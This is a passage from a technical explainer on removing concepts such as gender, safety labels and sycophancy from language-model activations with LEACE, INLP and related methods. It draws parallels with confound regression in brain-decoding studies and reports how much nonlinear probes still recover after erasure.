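Oracle LEACE edits activations using the label, and EleutherAI warns that the method can increase the information about the label that a nonlinear probe can extract. For example, suppose an activation is a single number, either 0 or 1, and a dataset has equally many biographies of men and women. The number is 1 in 40% of the men's biographies and 80% of the women's. The best probe guesses "woman" when the number is 1 and "man" when it is 0, and it is right 70% of the time. Oracle LEACE adds 0.2 to every man's number and subtracts 0.2 from every woman's, so both groups average 0.6. But the men's numbers are now 0.2 or 1.2, and the women's are −0.2 or 0.8. The two groups share no values, so a nonlinear probe can identify gender every time.

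The same thing happened in EleutherAI's preliminary experiments, where neural networks trained from scratch on the edited data often extracted the concept better than networks trained on the original data. EleutherAI therefore suggests using Oracle LEACE only on frozen models, which cannot learn the new pattern. Ordinary LEACE computes the edited activation from the original activation alone, so by the data-processing inequality it cannot add information about the label. In the example, it would set every number to 0.6.

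In a later post, EleutherAI derived a compromise called free-form LEACE. It replaces the label in the regression with f(x), the probability of the label given the activation, so it needs no labels once someone has estimated f. In the two-number example, its average squared change is about 1.17, between those of the other two versions. But f is hard to estimate well when activations have thousands of numbers.

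### Equal averages can hide unequal spread

The theorem makes a guarantee about a coefficient in a linear regression fitted after residualising. The later layers of a language model are neither linear nor refitted, so they may respond to differences that such a regression cannot use.

The simplest case is two classes that differ only in spread. Suppose the classes are equally common and an activation is a single number, normally distributed with mean 0 in both. Its variance is 1 in the narrow class and 9 in the wide class. Because the means are equal, the activation has zero covariance with the label, so neither regression on the label nor LEACE would remove anything.

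Yet large values, positive or negative, mostly come from the wide class. The two densities are equal where

exp(−x²/2) = (1/3) exp(−x²/18),

which gives x² = 2.25 ln 3, so x is 1.57 or −1.57. The best rule guesses "wide" when |x| is above 1.57. It is right for 88% of the narrow class and 60% of the wide class, or 74% overall. A nonlinear probe can learn this rule easily, and so can an MLP layer.

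More surprisingly, a rule with a single threshold also beats chance. Guessing "wide" when x is above 1.57 and "narrow" otherwise is right for 94% of the narrow class and 30% of the wide class, an average of 62%. This rule is linear because its boundary is one point on a line.

The 62% does not contradict linear guardedness, because the theorem in *LEACE* limits a probe's convex loss, not its accuracy. The threshold puts 70% of the wide class on the wrong side, some of it far away, where the logistic loss is large. With the score x − 1.57, the average logistic loss is about 1.29, compared with 0.69 for always predicting 50:50. Shrinking the weight on x reduces the loss, but never below 0.69. Logistic regression would therefore give x a weight of zero, which does not produce the 62% rule.

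A threshold set for another reason can still reveal the concept. Suppose x is the score of a hiring program that accepts everyone above 1.57. Both groups have the same average score, which is all that statistical parity requires in the sense *LEACE* uses. But the program accepts 30% of the wide group and 6% of the narrow group, so about 84% of those accepted come from the wide group.

Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, studied when a classifier's decisions leak a concept in this way. They proved that a yes-or-no linear classifier cannot leak the concept if no thresholded linear classifier could predict it from the activations. This condition is stronger than equal averages, and the unequal-variance example does not meet it.

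A linear classifier with more than two possible answers can sometimes recover a linearly erased concept completely. Ravfogel and colleagues describe four clusters of activations, one in each quadrant of a plane, with the concept alternating from one quadrant to the next. If the clusters are equally large and equally far from the centre, both classes average zero. A linear classifier with four answers can still identify the quadrant, which determines the concept, because choosing the highest of several linear scores is a nonlinear step. A language model's output layer also chooses among many tokens by comparing linear scores. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore reject an argument from earlier work, including INLP's, that a linear output layer could not recover a linearly erased concept.

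### Partialling out also removes what the concept shares with other variables

Subtracting everything that z linearly predicts can remove too much. In the regression example, residualising x reduces its variance from 2 to 1. This does not bias the coefficient, because the theorem concerns what x contributes beyond z. But a researcher who uses the residualised x to predict something else correlated with z loses part of the useful signal.

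This happened in the surgeon and nurse example in the previous section, where removing gender from a score for profession made male surgeons score lower than female surgeons.

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, tried to limit this damage with SPLICE, the projection that He and colleagues tested on chest X-rays under its later name, SPLINCE. It erases the concept and leaves the covariance between the activations and a chosen second label unchanged. No projection can do both if the concept and the second label vary along the same direction. SPLINCE preserves both the size and the direction of the covariance, and *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) notes that preserving only the size would be a weaker requirement.

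Holstege and colleagues tested it on prompts such as "the plumber wanted that", which a model could continue with "he" or "she". Each profession had a score for gender stereotypes (high for "plumber", low for "nurse") and another for factual gender (high for "waiter", low for "waitress"). They edited the last layer of Meta's Llama models to remove the stereotype and keep the facts. The table shows the factor by which a one-unit rise in each score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she", so 1 means no effect. SAL is an orthogonal projection that deletes the same direction as the other two edits.

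| Edit | Llama 2 7B, stereotype | Llama 2 7B, factual | Llama 3 8B, stereotype | Llama 3 8B, factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 15.71 | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| SAL | 0.80 | 5.90 | 0.87 | 3.50 |
| LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| SPLICE | 0.79 | 24.27 | 0.82 | 13.43 |

All three edits removed the stereotype effect and slightly reversed it. SPLICE kept more of the factual effect than LEACE did, but the effect was larger than the original in Llama 2 and smaller in Llama 3. Preserving a covariance exactly therefore did not preserve the model's behaviour. SPLICE also sometimes fails in middle layers.

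SPLICE also doesn't recover any information, because the lost signal lies in the deleted directions, and those must be deleted to make the averages equal. Holstege and colleagues proved that if researchers refit a linear classifier after the projection, with no penalty on large weights, every projection that deletes the same directions leads to the same predictions. SPLICE can therefore help only when the next step stays fixed, as in a language model, or when the refitting includes such a penalty.

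### Removing only the concept's own effect

Another response is to subtract less. Chaibub Neto (2020), in *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment as an alternative to linear residualization*, considers tasks where the outcome affects the measurements, as a disease affects a brain scan, and an unwanted variable, such as age, is associated with both.

Suppose disease severity y and age a each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6, and a measurement is x = 0.5a + 0.4y + noise. Regressing x on age alone gives a slope of 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.74. Of this slope, 0.24 comes from the disease, which is more severe in older patients. Ordinary residualisation subtracts 0.74a from x, which lowers its covariance with severity from 0.70 to 0.26.

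Chaibub Neto's method instead works in three steps:

1. On the training data, regress each measurement on both age and severity.
2. Subtract only the age term, here 0.5a.
3. On new data, subtract the age term with the same coefficient. This requires each patient's age but not the severity, which is what the model has to predict.

The coefficient of 0.5 is the effect of age after controlling for severity, so it is itself an application of the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem. The covariance with severity is now 0.40, which is the disease's own contribution. Chaibub Neto proved that, with enough data, this covariance is always at least as strong as after residualisation, even if the true relationships are not linear. Chaibub Neto also proved for a few special cases that the method's predictions have an average squared error no larger than those made after residualisation, and conjectured that linear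 models would do better with the method in general. In simulations, the method was more stable when the relationship between the unwanted variable and the outcome changed between training and test data.

A stronger covariance with severity is not always better, though. If age has a nonlinear effect on the measurement, subtracting a linear fit leaves some of that effect behind, which can strengthen the covariance too. The method also depends on knowing which variable influences which.

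It does not achieve linear guardedness either. The adjusted measurement, 0.4y + noise, still has a covariance of 0.24 with age, because severity is correlated with age. For the surgeons and nurses, a regression on both gender and profession gives gender a coefficient of zero, so the method subtracts nothing. Male and female surgeons keep the same score, but men still average 0.8 and women 0.2, so a linear probe can predict gender from the score.

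## What went wrong when neuroscientists regressed confounds out of brain data?

Neuroscientists used linear regression to subtract unwanted variables from brain scans years before INLP and LEACE existed. Depending on how they did it, the subtraction made their classifiers score worse than guessing, left part of the unwanted signal behind, or made the unwanted variable easier to decode from the scans than before. Some of these failures can also happen when researchers project a concept out of a language model's activations.

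### Decoding and confounds

In a decoding study, researchers train a classifier, called a decoder, to predict something about a person, or about what the person is doing, from a brain scan. The scan divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, with one number for each. The decoder makes predictions from these numbers, just as a probe makes predictions from a model's activations.

Scans are expensive, so researchers usually test the decoder by cross-validation. They split the participants into, say, ten parts called folds, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until every fold has served as the test set.

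A decoder can succeed by picking up a confound. *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data* (Snoek, Miletić and Scholte, 2019) defines a confound as a variable that is not of primary interest, correlates with the decoder's target, and affects the brain data. For example, schizophrenia is more common in men, and men's grey matter differs from women's, so a decoder that seems to detect schizophrenia may partly be detecting gender.

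To control for a confound, researchers usually use confound regression, which subtracts from each voxel the part that a linear regression predicts from the confound. They could instead give the decoder the confound as an extra input. In an ordinary regression, both methods would give every voxel the same coefficient, by the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem. But decoding studies report accuracy, not coefficients, and an extra input that correlates with the answer tends to raise accuracy.

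### Did the decoder find a rule or a reaction time?

In *Confounds in multivariate pattern analysis*, Todd, Nystrom and Cohen (2013) studied where the brain represents rules that link a stimulus to a response. Decoders appeared to detect these rules in the prefrontal cortex, but the traditional analysis, which compares average activity one voxel at a time, showed no effect there.

Todd and colleagues suspected that differences in reaction time explained the apparent rule representation. If half the participants respond more slowly under rule A and half under rule B, the differences cancel across the group, and so do their effects on average activity. But researchers train a separate decoder for each participant, and its accuracy is the same whichever rule was slower, so averaging the accuracies doesn't cancel the effect of reaction time. When Todd and colleagues controlled for reaction time,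 the apparent rule representation disappeared.

In *Coping with confounds in multivoxel pattern analysis*, Woolgar, Golland and Bode (2014) replied that reaction time had a negligible effect on rule decoding in their own data, with either of the two methods they used to remove it. They agreed that decoders are sensitive to confounds that the traditional analysis averages away, but did not think this justified returning to a less sensitive method.

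Snoek and colleagues later suggested another explanation for the disagreement. Todd and colleagues had regressed reaction time out of the whole dataset before cross-validating, which can lower accuracy even if the brain data contain a real signal. That the effect disappeared is therefore weak evidence that the decoders relied only on reaction time.

### How regression pushed decoders below chance

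Snoek and colleagues demonstrated the problem by decoding gender from the structural brain scans of 122 women and 95 men. The confound, brain size, correlated with gender at 0.588 when measured from grey matter and 0.645 when measured from white matter. A decoder given only brain size scored about 0.8, where guessing scores 0.5. Removing brain size should therefore make gender harder to decode, but it should not push any decoder's score below 0.5.

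Snoek and colleagues first tried subsampling, dropping participants until gender and brain size no longer correlated significantly, which left 117 people for the grey-matter analysis and 131 for the white-matter analysis. Losing that many people normally makes a decoder worse, yet many of the grey-matter scores went up because subsampling had tended to remove the people who were hardest to classify. In a simulated dataset they picked to show the effect clearly, accuracy rose from 59% to 80%. The decoder misclassified 75% of the examples that subsampling had dropped but only 20% of those it had kept, so the higher accuracy applied to an unusually easy sample rather than to the population.

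Confound regression over the whole dataset had the opposite effect. All the white-matter scores and some of the grey-matter scores fell significantly below chance.

The reason is easiest to see if the confound matches gender exactly. Regression then makes the averages for men and women equal in every voxel across the whole dataset. Suppose there are 100 men and 100 women, with 90 of each in the training set. If the women in the training set happen to average 0.1 higher than the men in some voxel, the ten women in the test set must average 0.9 lower than the ten men, because the differences have to cancel:

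90 × 0.1 = 10 × 0.9.

The decoder learns to associate a high value in a voxel with "woman", but in the test set high values are more common among men. Each voxel adds a little to the error. When Snoek and colleagues simulated pure noise with 1,000 features and a confound that matched the label perfectly, the decoder got every test example wrong.

With a weaker confound, the cancellation is only partial, but it still makes the correlations between features and label smaller than in random data. In 500 simulated noise datasets, accuracy was lower when these correlations were clustered more tightly around zero. A measure of how much the correlations changed between training and test sets, weighted by the decoder's coefficients, was strongly negatively correlated with accuracy (r = −0.93).

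*The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which a similar cause produces 0% accuracy without any regression. A participant does tasks A and B once in each of four runs, in the order AB in two runs and BA in the other two. The brain signal depends only on order, with 10 for the first task and 20 for the second. Over all four runs, both tasks average 15. But if an AB run is the test set, task A averages 16.7 in the other three runs and task B averages 13.3. The decoder learns that the higher signal means A, so it gets both tasks in the test run wrong. The same happens with every other run. Testing on two runs at a time, one in each order, brings accuracy back to 50%.

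### Fitting the regression inside each fold

Snoek and colleagues solved this by fitting the regression on the training folds only, then using the same coefficients to correct the test fold. The test examples then no longer had to cancel out the training examples. On simulated noise, accuracy stayed at 50% however strongly the confound correlated with the label. On the real scans, the decoders did worse than without any correction but still significantly better than chance, so the scans contained information about gender that brain size did not linearly explain. Snoek and colleagues concluded that, of the methods they had tested, only this one appropriately controlled for confounds.

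*Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice* (More, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2021) mostly supported that verdict. The researchers trained decoders to predict sex from the resting brain activity of 377 people, then tested them on 54 others. Without correction, the AUC was 0.838 or 0.874, depending on the features used. Regressing out confounds over the whole dataset brought balanced accuracy close to chance. Doing so within folds gave estimates closer to how well the decoders performed on the 54 new people.

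More and colleagues also tested whether the corrected features were still related to brain size. In the training data, a linear regression on all the corrected features together could not predict brain size, but in the new participants some of the features still correlated with it. A third group had 484 people aged 6 to 85, scanned on a different machine. Four ways of applying the correction to this group gave mixed results, and none was best for both kinds of feature. Fold-wise regression gives a fair estimate for people like those in the training data, but it doesn't guarantee that the correction will work elsewhere.

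### A linear decoder can detect a difference in spread

Görgen and colleagues found that a linear decoder can also use a difference in variance. In one experiment, 17 people pressed buttons with their left or right index finger, with 12 left presses and 3 right presses in each run. To avoid training on unequal numbers of examples, the researchers averaged the presses in each run into one estimate for each hand.

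The decoder then appeared to find information about the button press across large parts of the brain within two seconds of the press. This type of brain scanner measures changes in blood flow, which should not reveal a press until about four seconds later.

The averaging caused this, because an average of 3 noisy measurements has four times the variance of an average of 12. The right-hand estimates were therefore more spread out, even in parts of the brain where the two hands produced the same average activity. In a small sample, the average for the more variable class usually lands further from the true average by chance. A decoder that puts its boundary halfway between the two sample averages then assigns extreme values on that side to the more variable class, usually correctly. Sampling noise was thus enough to produce the kind of threshold that somebody had chosen manually in the previous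 section's unequal-variance example.

Görgen and colleagues confirmed this by running the same analysis on 10,000 sets of random numbers. The analysis produced a significant effect in 33% of them, instead of the expected 5%. Using equal numbers of left and right presses lowered the rate to 5.4%, and the early effect in the brain data disappeared too.

They recommend checking any new method this way, by running the complete analysis on simulated noise, on variables from the experiment's design such as trial order, and on other measurements such as reaction times. A conventional statistical test of those variables can miss the problem. In the four-run example, a t-test shows no difference between the tasks, although the decoder scores 0%.

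### Regression can add the confound to the data

Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) found in *Confound-leakage* that regressing out a confound could add information about it to features that had contained none, even when the regression was fitted within each fold. They call this confound leakage, which is different from the leakage that a new probe measures after an edit.

To study the extreme case, they used the label itself as the confound, so the regression removed what the classifier had to predict. In one dataset, the task was to predict whether a bank's customers would open a term deposit. The classifier was a small decision tree, which sorts examples by comparing particular features with thresholds. Its AUC was 0.75 on the original features and 0.98 after the regression, even though the corrected features had a median correlation of 0.99 with the originals.

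To test whether the regression had added a signal or uncovered an existing one by removing noise, Hamdan and colleagues shuffled each feature among the customers, so that it had no relationship with the label. The tree's AUC on the shuffled features was 0.48 before regression and 0.99 after. The shuffled features had no signal to uncover, so the regression must have added it.

The mechanism is the one in the Oracle LEACE example, but it works even if the two groups start out almost identical. Suppose a yes-or-no feature is 1 for 50 of 100 customers who opened a deposit and for 51 of 100 who didn't. Regressing it on the label subtracts each group's average:

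| Customer | Original value | Subtract | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened a deposit | 0 or 1 | 0.50 | −0.50 or 0.50 |
| Did not | 0 or 1 | 0.51 | −0.51 or 0.49 |

The correction turns an almost useless feature into one that identifies the group every time, since a decision tree needs only three thresholds to separate the four values. The problem usually remains after shuffling, because shuffling rarely leaves the two groups with exactly equal averages. It also remains when testing on new customers, because the researcher has to know each customer's group before subtracting 0.50 or 0.51.

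This mechanism requires features with limited precision, such as yes-or-no answers, ages in whole years or questionnaire scores. With two yes-or-no features from a heart disease dataset, a decision tree of 117 nodes had an AUC of 0.74. After regression, a tree of 5 nodes reached 0.99. In another test, Hamdan and colleagues tried to predict a random number from a single unrelated feature. Regression didn't help when the feature had all its decimal places, but once they rounded it, regression raised R², the share of variance explained, from −0.08 to 0.70.

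The other mechanism affects continuous features that aren't normally distributed. Suppose one group's values form two peaks, and the other group's values form a single narrow peak that overlaps one of them. Subtracting each group's average moves the narrow peak into the gap between the other two. The groups then have equal averages but overlap less, so a nonlinear classifier can separate them more easily. Hamdan and colleagues saw this in data on house prices. It also happened with skewed random features. With 100 such features, all unrelated to the label, a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) had an R² of 0.23 after regression, compared with −0.04 for normally distributed features. The effect grew with the number of features.

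Across ten benchmark datasets, removing the label by regression improved the predictions of every type of nonlinear model that they tried:

| Model | Datasets where predictions improved |
|---|---|
| Decision tree | 8 of 10 |
| Random forest | 7 of 10 |
| Small neural network | 7 of 10 |
| Support vector machine with a curved boundary | 5 of 10 |

Regressing out the confounds made linear models perform worse, as it should. Hamdan and colleagues found no confound leakage in linear models, but did not rule it out. Because a real confound is never identical to the label, they also simulated confounds whose correlation with the label ranged from 0.2 to 0.8. Regressing out at least one of these simulated confounds improved a random forest's performance on five of the ten datasets, and stronger confounds leaked more.

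The problem could mislead doctors. Hamdan and colleagues examined a classifier that detects attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from speech recordings. Many people with ADHD are also depressed, and a useful test should not mistake depression for ADHD. The data covered 126 people and 6,016 features. A random forest had an AUC of 0.71, which rose to 0.86 after the researchers regressed out age, sex, education and a depression score. Regressing out depression alone raised it to 0.91. But the same regression on shuffled features, which contained no information from anyone's speech, still gave an AUC of 0.84. After the correction, the classifier could have been diagnosing ADHD largely from the depression score.

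Some researchers fit the regression only on healthy people. This did not solve the problem in the ADHD data, where the AUC on shuffled features still rose from 0.51 to 0.79.

Hamdan and colleagues advise anyone whose classifier improves after confound regression to find out why, starting with a test on shuffled features. This test can miss confound leakage. In one simulation, regression raised R² from 0.29 to 0.42 through leakage alone, but R² stayed near zero on shuffled features. The leak depended on the feature having a different distribution in each group, and shuffling across groups removed that difference. Shuffling within each group preserved it and revealed the leak. Hamdan and colleagues know of no procedure that can rule out confound leakage completely.

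Fold-wise regression is still in use. *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control* calls its version "leakage-safe" because no information from the test set influences the fit. This precaution protects against the error that Snoek and colleagues found, but not against confound leakage. The study's test on a new group of participants used linear decoders, which are less likely than nonlinear ones to pick up confound leakage.

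### Testing whether a model's predictions depend on the confound

None of these corrections is certain to work, so researchers need a way to check the finished model. *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models* (Spisak, 2022) proposed one. Checking whether the predictions correlate with the confound is not enough, because if older participants score lower on an intelligence test, a perfect model will also predict lower scores for them.

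Spisak's partial confounder test checks whether a model's predictions depend on the confound more than the true scores can explain. It makes many shuffled copies of the confound, such as participants' ages, that keep age's relationship to the true scores but have no further connection to the predictions. If the real ages match the predictions more closely than nearly all the copies do, the model is probably biased by age. The p-value is the share of copies that match at least as closely as the real ages. When a confound accounted for about 4% of the variance in the predictions, the test detected it at least 94% of the time with 1,000 participants.

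The companion full confounder test checks whether the confound alone could explain the model's success. Neither test requires retraining the model, and both allow for a nonlinear relationship between its predictions and the true answers.

Spisak tested models that predicted intelligence from the brain connections of 999 people. Without correction, age and scan date biased the predictions. After confound regression, the test found no remaining bias from either. In models that predicted autism in 866 people scanned at many centres, a popular correction method, COMBAT, reduced the bias from the scanning centre but left a detectable amount (p = 0.009). Confound regression left no detectable bias, and the AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.75. These were linear models, so the regression may well have uncovered a real signal by removing differences between scanners.

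An auditor could use the same test on a classifier that predicts profession from edited activations, to see whether its predictions still depend on gender among people in the same profession. The result would apply only to that classifier, because gender might still be recoverable from the same activations with a different one.

### Which failures can happen with projection?

Ordinary projection and LEACE cannot cause the kind of confound leakage that Hamdan and colleagues found, because neither uses the label of the example it edits. Oracle LEACE does use that label, so it can cause this leakage. If a probe performs better on new data after an ordinary projection, the edit has made existing information easier to find.

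Projection has the same problem as confound regression when it is fitted and tested on the same data. If researchers cross-validate a linear probe on the same activations they used to fit LEACE, any difference between the class averages in the training folds must reverse in the test fold. In the earlier example with 7,680 activations, the best linear probe still reached 62% on new data, but a probe cross-validated in ten folds on the fitting data would score below 20%.

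A score that low would be an obvious warning. But a nonlinear probe may also pick up a real signal that raises its accuracy while the reversal lowers it. The score could then end up near 50%, making the erasure look complete when it wasn't. Researchers can avoid this by fitting the edit on the training examples only. They can also run the whole procedure on random activations, as Görgen and colleagues advise, where a correct procedure should give 50% on average.

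The differences that More and colleagues found between groups of participants correspond to the earlier problem of fitting an edit on biographies and applying it to court judgments.

Nonlinear information can also survive a projection. Snoek and colleagues noted that the method they recommended removes only linear effects, so a nonlinear decoder might still use the confound. They suggested replacing the linear regression with a nonlinear one. Neuroscientists can also reduce the risk by choosing a linear decoder, although Görgen and colleagues' button-press experiment shows that this is not always enough. Researchers who edit a language model's activations don't have that choice, because the model's later layers are nonlinear.

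## How much of the concept can a nonlinear probe still recover?

After LEACE, a small neural network still predicts the erased concept 18 to 19 percentage points more accurately than always guessing the most common label, on average across three concepts in 13 language models. After INLP, the margin is 14 to 16 points. Results vary widely between models and concepts. In a few cases the network can't recover the concept, but in Mistral-7B it still detects sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, 92% of the time.

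### The first evidence came from word vectors

Gonen and Goldberg tested two methods of removing gender from word vectors in *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019). One method projects out a gender direction computed from ten word pairs, such as "woman" and "man". The other trains new vectors that concentrate gender in a single number, which users can then drop.

Gonen and Goldberg took the 5,000 words that had leaned most strongly towards one gender or the other, such as "petite" and "rookie". They used 1,000 of these words to train a kernel classifier, which compares each new vector with the training examples and can therefore draw a curved boundary. On the other 4,000, it was 88.9% accurate after the projection, 96.5% with the retrained vectors, and just over 98% with the original vectors.

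Their explanation is that a projection changes how close a word is to "he" and "she" but hardly changes its distance from most other words. "Nurse" is no longer closer to explicitly female words than to explicitly male ones, but it is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver".

Much of the gender information they recovered was probably linear, though. They also used k-means, which ignores labels, to sort the 1,000 most gendered words into two clusters. After the projection, the clusters still matched gender for 92.5% of the words. K-means separates two clusters with a flat boundary, so a linear classifier could have done equally well. Ravfogel and colleagues confirmed in 2020 that removing a few hand-picked directions is not enough. After they removed ten from GloVe vectors, a linear classifier still predicted gender with 80.7% accuracy, compared with 54.4% after ten rounds of INLP.

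The same experiments gave better evidence that nonlinear information remained. After 35 rounds of INLP, linear classifiers had fallen to chance, but a neural network with one hidden layer still identified gender 85.0% of the time. A kernel classifier of the type Gonen and Goldberg had used did no better than chance on these vectors, so using that classifier alone would have suggested that the gender information was gone.

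*Kernelized Concept Erasure* compared more probes in 2022. After linear erasure, a linear classifier predicted gender with 54% accuracy, a small neural network with 97%, three kinds of kernel classifier with 93% to 98%, and a fourth kind with 49%. The paper's introduction reports that a kernel classifier exceeded 99% after linear erasure, but its detailed results show that level only before erasure. In this experiment, a neural network produced the edited vectors by imitating the projection, so imperfect imitation may have preserved some gender information.

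All these studies labelled words by their position along the original "he" to "she" direction and tested only those near the two ends. This makes gender unusually easy to recover, because the two groups start out perfectly separated.

### Measurements on 13 language models

Avitan and colleagues studied a more realistic case in July 2026. They edited activations from the middle layer of Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Mistral models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. They tested 39 combinations of model and concept, where the concepts were sycophancy, the gender of the person in a biography, and whether a chatbot's response was safe.

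For each combination, they fitted the edit on 7,200 examples and trained a new two-layer network with 128 hidden units to predict the concept from the edited activations. They then tested the network on 2,400 other examples. They counted its accuracy as chance if it was within half a point of what always guessing the most common class would score.

| Edit | Average leakage (percentage points) | Combinations at chance |
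|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.6 | 5 of 39 |
| INLP | 13.6 | 8 of 39 |
| LEACE, then removing a covariance difference | 8.9 | 16 of 39 |

These figures are for edits that reduce accuracy on a second concept, such as profession, by at most 10 points. With a limit of 1 point, LEACE leaves 18.3 points of leakage and INLP leaves 14.1, although not every combination meets the limit.

Elsewhere the paper gives slightly higher averages, about 19 for LEACE and 15 to 16 for INLP. Those averages use the distance from the majority guess in either direction, whereas in the table above, scores below the majority guess partly offset those above it. At the strictest limit, the two INLP averages also cover different numbers of combinations. Neither difference explains the gap for LEACE, whose average doesn't fall below the majority guess for any concept and whose itemised results average 18.6. Small variations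 between training runs of the probes may account for the rest.

The third edit in the table targets differences in spread between the classes, which LEACE leaves in place. Avitan and colleagues subtracted one class's covariance matrix from the other's, found the two directions in which the variances differed most, and projected those out as well. Deleting these two more dimensions, out of at least 896, halved the leakage. Each step of this edit is linear, so a linear edit can remove information that only a nonlinear probe can read, provided it deletes the right directions.

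The leakage after LEACE is almost certainly nonlinear. The network trained on the same examples that Avitan and colleagues used to fit the edit. In those examples the class averages were exactly equal, so the network had no linear difference to learn. An attacker with newly labelled examples might do better, because LEACE leaves a small linear difference in data it was not fitted on.

### Sycophancy is easier to erase than gender

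The results depend heavily on the concept. The table shows the network's average accuracy over the 13 models.

| Concept | Majority guess | After LEACE | After also removing the covariance difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 56.0% | 69.3% | 56.3% |
| Gender | 53.9% | 74.3% | 68.7% |
| Safety | 51.0% | 73.2% | 62.5% |

Avitan and colleagues describe sycophancy as a concept that linear methods already solve. That holds for INLP in most of the models and for LEACE with the covariance step in 12 of 13, but LEACE alone reduced the nonlinear probe to chance in only four. In Mistral-7B, the probe's accuracy was 92.0% after LEACE alone and 55.1%, the majority rate, after the covariance step removed two more directions. After INLP, it was only 0.3 points above that rate. INLP removes many directions, so it probably removed the ones with unequal variance too.

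Gender was much harder to remove. Even after the covariance step, the network's accuracy on gender did not fall to chance in any model. In Llama-3.2-3B, the network beat the majority guess by 35 points after LEACE, by 32 after INLP and by 25 after the covariance step. Results for safety varied more between models. The covariance step lowered the network's accuracy from 75.2% almost to chance in the smallest Qwen model, but only from 82.5% to 81.1% in Mistral-7B.

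Nonlinear probes did not consistently recover more from larger models. After LEACE, their accuracy on gender was 70.9% for the smallest Qwen model and 85.7% for the largest, but about 70% for both the 1-billion and the 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3.

LEACE seemed to erase gender completely only in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, where the network scored exactly the majority rate. But after the covariance step, a new network scored 60.6%. A projection cannot add information about gender, so the information must have remained after LEACE, and the first network failed to detect it. Some of the other chance-level results may also be probe failures.

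### Image embeddings leak less

Avitan and colleagues also tested 40 facial attributes, such as baldness, in the image model CLIP's embeddings of celebrity photographs. An embedding is the vector that the model outputs for a whole image. LEACE left 6.4 points of leakage on average and brought 16 attributes to chance. INLP left 5.5 points and brought 26 to chance. LEACE with the covariance step left 5.1 points and brought 22 to chance.

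These numbers make erasure look better than it was, because some attributes are rare. If 2% of people in the photographs are bald, always guessing "not bald" is right 98% of the time, and even a perfect probe can beat that by only 2 points. For "attractive", a label that splits the photographs more evenly, leakage after LEACE was 15.3 points. The high AUCs He and colleagues found on the same collection are a better guide, since AUC does not depend on how common an attribute is. The probes in the newer study also had only 1,200 training images each, so they may have missed subtler patterns.

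### When does nothing remain?

Linear probes fail when the edited activations have the same average in both classes. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) explains that stopping every possible probe requires the edited activations to have the same distribution in both classes.

In one simple case, linear erasure achieves this. A Gaussian distribution is completely determined by its average and its covariance matrix. Suppose both classes are Gaussian with the same average m after the edit, and with covariances Σ₀ and Σ₁. A probe's best evidence about an activation x is the ratio of the two densities, and its logarithm is

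log p₁(x)/p₀(x) = ½ (x − m)·(Σ₀⁻¹ − Σ₁⁻¹)(x − m) + constant.

If the covariances are equal, the first term vanishes and the constant is zero. Both classes are then equally likely to produce any given activation, so no probe can do better than always guessing the same class. If the covariances differ, the best boundary is curved, as in the earlier example of a narrow and a wide class.

Small differences in covariance can add up over many dimensions. Suppose an activation's coordinates are independent Gaussians with mean 0 in both classes, and each has variance 1 in one class and 1.3 in the other. The best probe is 53% accurate when it uses one coordinate and 82% accurate when it uses the sum of the squares of 100 coordinates.

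In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) observed a covariance difference of this kind in an image model. They trained the model to classify birds while LEACE removed the background, land or water, from a middle layer. A new linear probe detected the background with an AUC of only 0.59, but a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. The land and water classes had matching averages, but their covariances pointed in different directions. The layers before the edit were still learning, so they could have moved information about the background into the covariances during training. The result therefore shows that a concept can survive in the covariances, but it doesn't measure how much of the concept LEACE leaves in a model that is no longer learning.

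A nonlinear probe can sometimes recover the concept even when the two classes have matching covariances. A probe that uses squares and products of the numbers in an activation is a linear probe on a longer list of features. By the theorem in *LEACE*, it fails if every feature on that list has the same average in both classes. Other probes use cubes or more complicated features, whose averages must also match. Saillenfest and Lemberger's method uses a distance measure that covers infinitely many such features and is zero only when the two classes have identical distributions.

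In practice, researchers run out of data long before that. An activation of 5,376 numbers has more than 14 million squares and products, and Avitan and colleagues had 7,200 training examples. They removed only the two largest covariance differences and reported that removing a third direction did not reduce leakage further. So the remaining information about gender is probably spread thinly over many directions or held in patterns that covariances do not capture.

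Clusters could produce such patterns, as in the earlier example with four quadrants. If gender shifts the activations one way among nurses and the opposite way among surgeons, a nonlinear probe can detect gender by combining the profession with the direction of the shift. To address this problem, Ravfogel and colleagues trained each round of INLP on a single, randomly chosen profession in their fairness experiments.

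### Could the probe be inferring the concept from something else?

One objection to all these measurements is that a strong probe can learn to infer the label from other information. If an activation still encodes that someone is a nurse, a probe can guess that the person is a woman. The probe would then appear to detect leftover gender information when it is using profession, which the edit was supposed to keep.

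Whether it matters that a probe relies on profession to recover gender depends on the purpose of the edit. Someone trying to keep gender private has the same problem however an attacker infers it. But the probe would mislead a researcher who wants to know whether the model still represents gender separately from profession.

Memorisation can't explain the results, because Gonen and Goldberg, like Avitan and colleagues, tested their probes on new examples. For sycophancy, the covariance step is also a good control. In Mistral-7B, it reduced the network's accuracy from 92% to chance, while accuracy on the second concept, which answer a person preferred, fell by only 0.1 points. If the network could have inferred sycophancy from the rest of the activation, removing two directions would hardly have lowered its accuracy. It must have relied on a specific pattern in those directions.

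Avitan and colleagues' nonlinear eraser provides the best control for gender. After erasure, the same type of network predicted gender no better than always guessing the majority class, although accuracy on profession had fallen by only 1.4 points on average. So the network did not infer gender from profession, even though profession was still easy to decode. This makes it less likely that profession explains most of the 20 points that remained after LEACE.

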